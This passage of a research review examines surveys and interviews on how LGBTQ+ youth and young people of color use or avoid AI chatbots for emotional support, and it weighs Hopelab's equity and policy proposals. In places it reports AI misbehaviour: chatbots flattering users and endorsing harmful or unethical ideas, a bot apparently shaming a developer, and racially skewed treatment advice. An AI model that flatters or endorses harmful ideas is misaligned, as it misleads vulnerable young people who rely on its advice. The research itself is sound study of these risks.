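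In 2023, about 15% of all LGBTQ+ young people and 9% of their peers had never used generative AI and associated it with cheating or stealing. The later gap found by the Rithm Project is wider, but its group was defined differently and included some AI users. AI had also become much more common by then, so avoiding it was a more deliberate choice. Surgo Health attributes the overrepresentation of LGBTQ+ youth in its distressed and distrustful group to stress and worries about safety and control, not to lack of access.

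LGBTQ+ youth in the Rithm Project's survey also had the lowest rates of nearly every risky behavior it measured, including depending on AI, relying on it emotionally and using it in place of people. This is surprising because they more often felt anxious, felt like a burden or felt they had no one to turn to. The last two feelings were among the best predictors of dependence on AI, according to *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’*, The 74's article on the survey.

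LGBTQ+ youth may have lower rates of risky AI behaviors partly because fewer of them use AI. If the rates cover everyone in each group, this alone would make them about a quarter lower for LGBTQ+ youth, even if those who used AI behaved exactly like other users. Groos gives no percentages for the risky behaviors, so it is unclear whether LGBTQ+ users are also more careful. The one exception to the lower rates was hiding AI use, which was more common among LGBTQ+ youth. Some may hide it because their friends disapprove of AI, and others because their conversations would reveal their sexuality or gender identity.

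### Why some abstain and others turn to AI anyway

Groos took these results to Will Liem, a researcher who studies how LGBTQ+ teens explore their identity with and without AI. He works with an advisory council of 20 to 30 LGBTQ+ teens on a private Discord server. Liem had planned to build an AI tool with them, and many were interested at first. During 2025, as they read about AI's environmental costs, the exploitation of workers and the sources of training data, many turned against the idea. One teen who hoped to become an artist avoided AI because it seemed like the opposite of human creativity.

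Liem argues that young people who grow up in systems hostile to them learn early to ask who benefits and who gets hurt, and then ask the same about AI. This explanation fits the abstainers' stated motives, but it would be hard to distinguish from others. For example, opposition to AI may have spread within the online communities where many LGBTQ+ teens spend their time.

Other teens he interviewed did turn to AI, usually because the people they would rather have asked seemed unavailable. A bisexual Muslim teen expected a backlash from his community and found only hostility on Reddit. ChatGPT gave him much the same answers about being queer and Muslim, but more gently, which made them easier to accept.

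The nine interviewees in Hopelab's study associated chatbot use with unsupportive surroundings, but another of Liem's cases does not fit that pattern. A girl in her first relationship with another girl had plenty of support, at a school where she thought about a third of students were openly queer. When she asked her friends how to be a better partner, they told her she was doing everything right. She wanted criticism, so she asked ChatGPT.

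She went to AI for an "unbiased" view while knowing that AI is biased. Liem resolves the contradiction by distinguishing two kinds of bias. AI picks up bias from unrepresentative training data, while people who know you may be prejudiced or just too kind. His participants found AI's bias easier to deal with because they could reword a question or stop using the tool. AI's bias may be harder to deal with for someone who doesn't notice it. Groos, who studies responsible AI, found that ChatGPT described her strengths for job interviews in overly gentle, feminine terms, and she worries about the effect on a confused 14-year-old.

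Liem also thinks AI is less useful than social media for showing teens the many ways to be queer, since a chatbot tends to steer toward a single answer. One participant found ChatGPT's questions about asexuality more helpful than online quizzes that assigned a label, but then talked the possible labels over with a partner and tried them out among friends. All of his participants wished for a person they could trust, and none wished for a better app. His cases suggest reasons for using or avoiding AI but don't show how common each reason is, because his council is small and teens who join a research group about AI probably think about it more than most.

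## Why do some young people turn to chatbots for support, and what risks does Hopelab see for marginalized groups?

The 2024 report's only evidence on emotional support comes from teens' written answers when SSRS asked what adults should know about teens and AI. Some described chatbots as company. One white girl wrote that teens use AI because they are lonely and because "real people are mean and judging sometimes and AI isn't". A white LGBTQ+ girl wrote, "That robot makes me feel important." Others said teens ask AI questions that adults won't answer or that teens are scared to ask their parents. A white LGBTQ+ boy wrote that some teens need help talking and don't think they can trust anyone.

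The Center for Digital Thriving and its partners warn that these answers show themes but not how common those themes are. Hopelab was less careful in its own summary, writing that "many teens" described AI as a conversation partner, while the joint report used "some". The answers also don't tie companionship to marginalized groups. Of the ten answers the researchers quote on this theme, seven came from white teens and three from LGBTQ+ teens.

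### The 2026 interviews

In spring 2026, Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving asked 30 people aged 14 to 22 directly about emotional support, oversampling LGBTQ+ young people and young people of color. Nineteen high school students took part in four focus groups, which included people who did and didn't use AI for support. The other 11, chosen because they used AI for support, gave individual interviews. The results appear in Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026).

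The interviews can't show how many young people turn to chatbots for each reason. They also can't show whether any reason is more common in marginalized groups, because everyone Hopelab quotes is nonbinary or a person of color.

Some young people use chatbots to avoid burdening others. A multiracial nonbinary young adult used to tell a friend about problems with a partner. After the friend went through a breakup and no longer wanted to hear about conflicts, the young adult talked to a chatbot out of respect. Hopelab worries about this because friendships grow when people ask each other for help. It cites research by Bernasco and colleagues (2026) suggesting that talking through problems with friends does more good than harm. But some interviewees used chatbots to get closer to people, for instance to word an email to a grieving friend.

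Some young people turn to chatbots for secrecy and freedom from judgment. A Black teen girl asked chatbots questions about her body because she felt no judgment there. A white nonbinary young adult with "severe trust issues" felt safe because a ChatGPT log can be deleted and "it's just exclusive to you". Hopelab points out that the companies behind chatbots hold these conversations, can suffer data breaches and have their own reasons to use the data. Its one example of an AI acting against someone fits poorly because it involved a bot that apparently shamed a software developer over a rejected code change. The privacy risk is still real and is probably greatest for people who could lose their home or family if what they confide got out, such as a sexuality they have kept hidden.

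A Black young woman talked to ChatGPT about microaggressions, everyday slights that convey prejudice, because her white best friend would not have understood them. A Latino young man preferred chatbots to therapy because ChatGPT answered as if it had been through the same thing, while a therapist might offer only empathy. ChatGPT only simulates this shared experience, and Hopelab asks how it compares with talking to a person who can relate and might also offer a different view. The young man seemed partly aware of the problem, remarking that ChatGPT "knows what you want to hear".

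Some young people turn to chatbots because they are always available. One Black young woman asked a chatbot at four in the morning how to manage stress, and it taught her a grounding exercise that therapists also use. But constant availability can also strain friendships. The nonbinary young adult who had turned to a chatbot out of respect for a friend "started to get really irritated" when friends were slow to reply. This is the only harm to a friendship that an interviewee reports.

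A multiracial young woman asked ChatGPT for a neutral view on whether she was in the wrong in a conflict, because her friends tended to take her side. But a Black teen girl warned that chatbots also tell users what they want to hear. Hopelab cites research by Cheng and colleagues (2026) that supports her warning. It found that chatbots were more likely than people to endorse unethical or harmful behavior, and that people who got advice from a flattering chatbot became less willing to apologize.

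Some interviewees found their parents' advice too shallow and got more concrete advice from chatbots. An Asian teen boy's father just told him to focus on a soccer game, while a chatbot gave him specific steps for calming down. A white nonbinary young adult estranged from their family used the chatbot in place of adults who weren't there. Bad advice is especially risky for someone in that position because they have few people to catch a mistake. Clark (2025), which Hopelab also cites, found that every chatbot in one study endorsed at least one harmful idea.

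Stigma may be another reason. On the podcast Health Affairs This Week, Caroline Figueroa, a scientist and Hopelab fellow, described a teen whose culture stigmatizes seeking help for mental health.

Hopelab presents most of the risks as things it "wonders" about, which is appropriate because interviews and focus groups with 30 people at one point in time can't show whether chatbots weaken friendships or make people less tolerant of disagreement.

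### How many young people use chatbots for support?

Estimates of the share of AI users who seek mental health support range from 3% to 70%, according to a review cited in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*. Results from surveys of young people vary almost as much.

The most informative US survey for comparing racial groups is *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), the *JAMA Pediatrics* study mentioned earlier. It included 1,009 people from a probability panel, surveyed in November 2025. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a survey of 24,132 students in England from early 2025.

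Other surveys found much higher rates than the English one, including surveys of nearly 11,000 teens in Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* and 2,020 students in the University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026). In October 2026, NPR reported on a Jed Foundation survey of 5,500 schoolchildren in a story OPB republished as *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). In November, the polling company Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 young people, which Gault (2026) describes in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

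| Survey | Ages and place | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | Mostly 11 to 18, England | Choosing AI from a list of sources of mental health support, past year | 2.7% |
| McBain and colleagues | 12 to 21, US | Ever asking a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | 13 to 17, England and Wales | Turning to chatbots for mental health support | One in four |
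| University of Bath | Students at one English university | Using generative AI for mental health support, past six months | One in four |
| Gallup | 15 to 22, 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Jed Foundation | 9 to 17, US | Using AI for schoolwork and also for companionship or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two thirds |
| Gallup | 15 to 22, 16 countries | Asking AI for advice | 68% |

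Much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, told NPR that before a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would be fine. The Jed Foundation's survey would count him, but he might not call this mental health support. The English survey was especially likely to miss people like him because it asked students where they had gone for mental health support and listed AI alongside options ranging from information websites to specialist services. Okechukwu and colleagues say this may have lowered their estimate.

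Age explains less of the difference between the English and American figures. In McBain and colleagues' sample, about 10% of those aged 12 to 14 had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19% of those aged 15 to 17 and 25% of those aged 18 to 21 (unweighted). More than half of the English students were in the school years for ages 11 to 14. If they had all used chatbots at the American rates for their ages, the English total would have been about 14%, still five times the actual figure.

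Timing also matters because use was growing quickly. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) found a US rate of 13.1% in February and March 2025, around the time of the English survey. Adjusting for timing as well lowers the expected English figure to about 9%. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to wording, since the Youth Endowment Fund found a high rate in England and Wales.

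### Do marginalized groups use chatbots for support more?

The US evidence on race is mixed. Pew found a gap between Black and white teens (21% against 8%), but in McBain and colleagues' 2026 study, 17% of Black, 20% of Latino and 18% of white respondents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, before weighting.

After weighting and adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics, Black respondents' odds of having done so were 0.79 times those of white respondents, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.40 to 1.55. (Odds are the chance of doing something divided by the chance of not doing it.) Pew's percentages imply odds about three times as high for Black teens as for white teens, well outside that range. The two surveys found roughly similar rates among Black respondents but different rates among white respondents. This may be partly because McBain and colleagues included young adults.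 White teens may also be less likely to describe asking a chatbot for advice about stress as "emotional support", but this is a guess.

The same study did find that Black users were more likely than white users to seek advice at least monthly, with odds 5.45 times as high. But this comparison covers only people who used chatbots for advice, including 16 Black respondents. The confidence interval runs from 1.44 to 20.66, so the difference could be modest or very large.

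The English study gives clearer evidence that use is higher in marginalized groups, though its sample came mainly from schools in Oxfordshire and Liverpool that agreed to take part. Transgender and gender-diverse students had 2.24 times the odds of using AI for mental health support. Students in every ethnic minority group also had higher odds than white students, and Asian students had 3.27 times the odds. Okechukwu and colleagues adjusted for depression, anxiety, loneliness and bullying, so differences in those problems probably don't fully explain the gaps. They did not compare students by sexual orientation.

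The result for transgender students fits Hopelab's 2023 chatbot survey, in which transgender and nonbinary respondents were more likely than other LGBTQ+ respondents to have had ongoing conversations with chatbots. It fits less well with the Rithm Project's finding that LGBTQ+ youth as a whole were less emotionally reliant on AI than others. Both findings could be true if cisgender LGBTQ+ young people rely on it much less.

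Most users in these studies had not replaced people with chatbots. In England, 92% of those who used AI for mental health support had also used another source, and 46% had used formal services. In the US, people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot for advice, perhaps because people with more severe problems seek help from more sources. But 63% of the English users wanted more support than they had, and 63% of users in McBain and colleagues' study had told nobody that they asked chatbots for advice.

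The surveys also don't show whether chatbots help or harm. The Jed Foundation found that students who turned to AI when in distress had worse mental health, and Gallup found that those who used AI as a companion were lonelier. This may be because unhappy young people seek out chatbots or because chatbots make them unhappier. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that early evidence points to both.

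### Hopelab's case for equity

In the 2024 report, Hopelab and its partners argue that developers should design for varied users because young people differ. They also want LGBTQ+ young people and young people of color to join discussions about responsible technology, and policies that combine young people's experience with professional expertise. Their data support some of these recommendations better than others.

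| Recommendation | Support in the 2024 report | What the researchers did not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Design for varied users | Groups differed in what they used AI for, why they avoided it and what they expected | Whether existing tools serve some groups worse |
| Teach skills and build confidence | 23% of non-users did not know how to use the tools | Whether teaching would change this |
| Reduce harmful content and inaccurate mental health advice | Some teens wrote that AI could damage self-esteem | How many young people had suffered harm |
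| Promote equal access to the benefits | 10% of non-users said they lacked access, with no significant racial gap | Differences by income |
| Involve LGBTQ+ young people and young people of color | LGBTQ+ respondents were more pessimistic about AI | Whether their involvement improves tools or policies |

The survey also did not test whether chatbots gave biased answers, so the call to involve marginalized young people rests mainly on the principle that people should have a say in technology that affects them. That is a reasonable basis, but it is not evidence that chatbots currently treat these groups worse.

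Davis Austria, a nurse researcher at Xavier University of Louisiana, argues that teens should help shape AI in The Fulcrum's *Teens Are Confiding in AI. Instead, They Should Help Shape It*. He is developing The // DoubleSlash Project with money from Hopelab's fellowship program. The project will recruit a small, mainly Southern team of young people of color and LGBTQ+ young people, including some from historically Black colleges, to test chatbots' answers and document harms. It will also produce a toolkit to help teens recognize when AI has misunderstood them. Austria planned to start the first group in fall 2026.

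Austria argues that a chatbot may misgender a teen, miss the role of racism or family rejection, or mistake slang for a suicide threat. As evidence that Black young people get worse advice, he cites McBain and colleagues' 2025 study, in which Black users' odds of finding the advice helpful were only 0.15 times those of white users. The finding is fragile because only about 13 Black respondents rated the advice, if they sought it at the average rate. In a later survey by McBain's team, all 16 Black users gave the same rating, almost certainly that the advice was helpful, since only 8% of all users found it unhelpful. Austria also misdescribes the 2025 study's 13.1% figure, which is the share of young people who had sought such advice from generative AI, as the share who had used generative AI at all.

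A Cedars-Sinai study that Austria cites is stronger evidence of bias. Researchers gave four AI systems the same psychiatric cases with and without cues about the patient's race. For African American patients, the systems sometimes left out medication and focused more on reducing alcohol use. But the study tested treatment recommendations, not conversations with teens.

Austria's best example of what young people can contribute is Roo, Planned Parenthood's sexual health chatbot. A transgender teen who tested it found it "not so inclusive", and Planned Parenthood changed gendered wording in response to feedback from LGBTQ+ teens. He also cites a trial in 12 Australian schools in which depression scores fell among students who used a program designed with young people. The program was a lesson and an app, not an AI chatbot, and the trial did not compare it with a version designed without young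 people, so the trial can't establish that involving them improved the results.

Hopelab made broader policy proposals in its 2026 article *Teens Are Turning to AI for Emotional Support. Our Policies Aren't Ready*, which drew on workshops at Stanford with clinicians, researchers, young people and technology companies. The article calls for chatbots that encourage offline friendships and flatter users less, a formal role for adolescents in designing and testing AI, and enforceable standards for responding to suicidal thoughts, self-harm and eating disorders. Figueroa, who co-wrote the article, has separately proposed that chatbots should not sound overconfident when giving social advice and that schools should teach young people which advice to distrust.

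None of the article's three main proposals is specific to race or LGBTQ+ identity, which could make one of them risky for some LGBTQ+ teens. Hopelab wants safeguards against chatbots that help conceal a teen's distress from parents or caregivers. That would be sensible for many teens, but Austria warns that "talk to your parents" can be dangerous advice for someone whose family might reject them for coming out. Hopelab also recommends steering teens toward "trusted adults", who need not be parents. Crisis standards would have to preserve the distinction between trusted adults and parents to be safe for LGBTQ+ teens.
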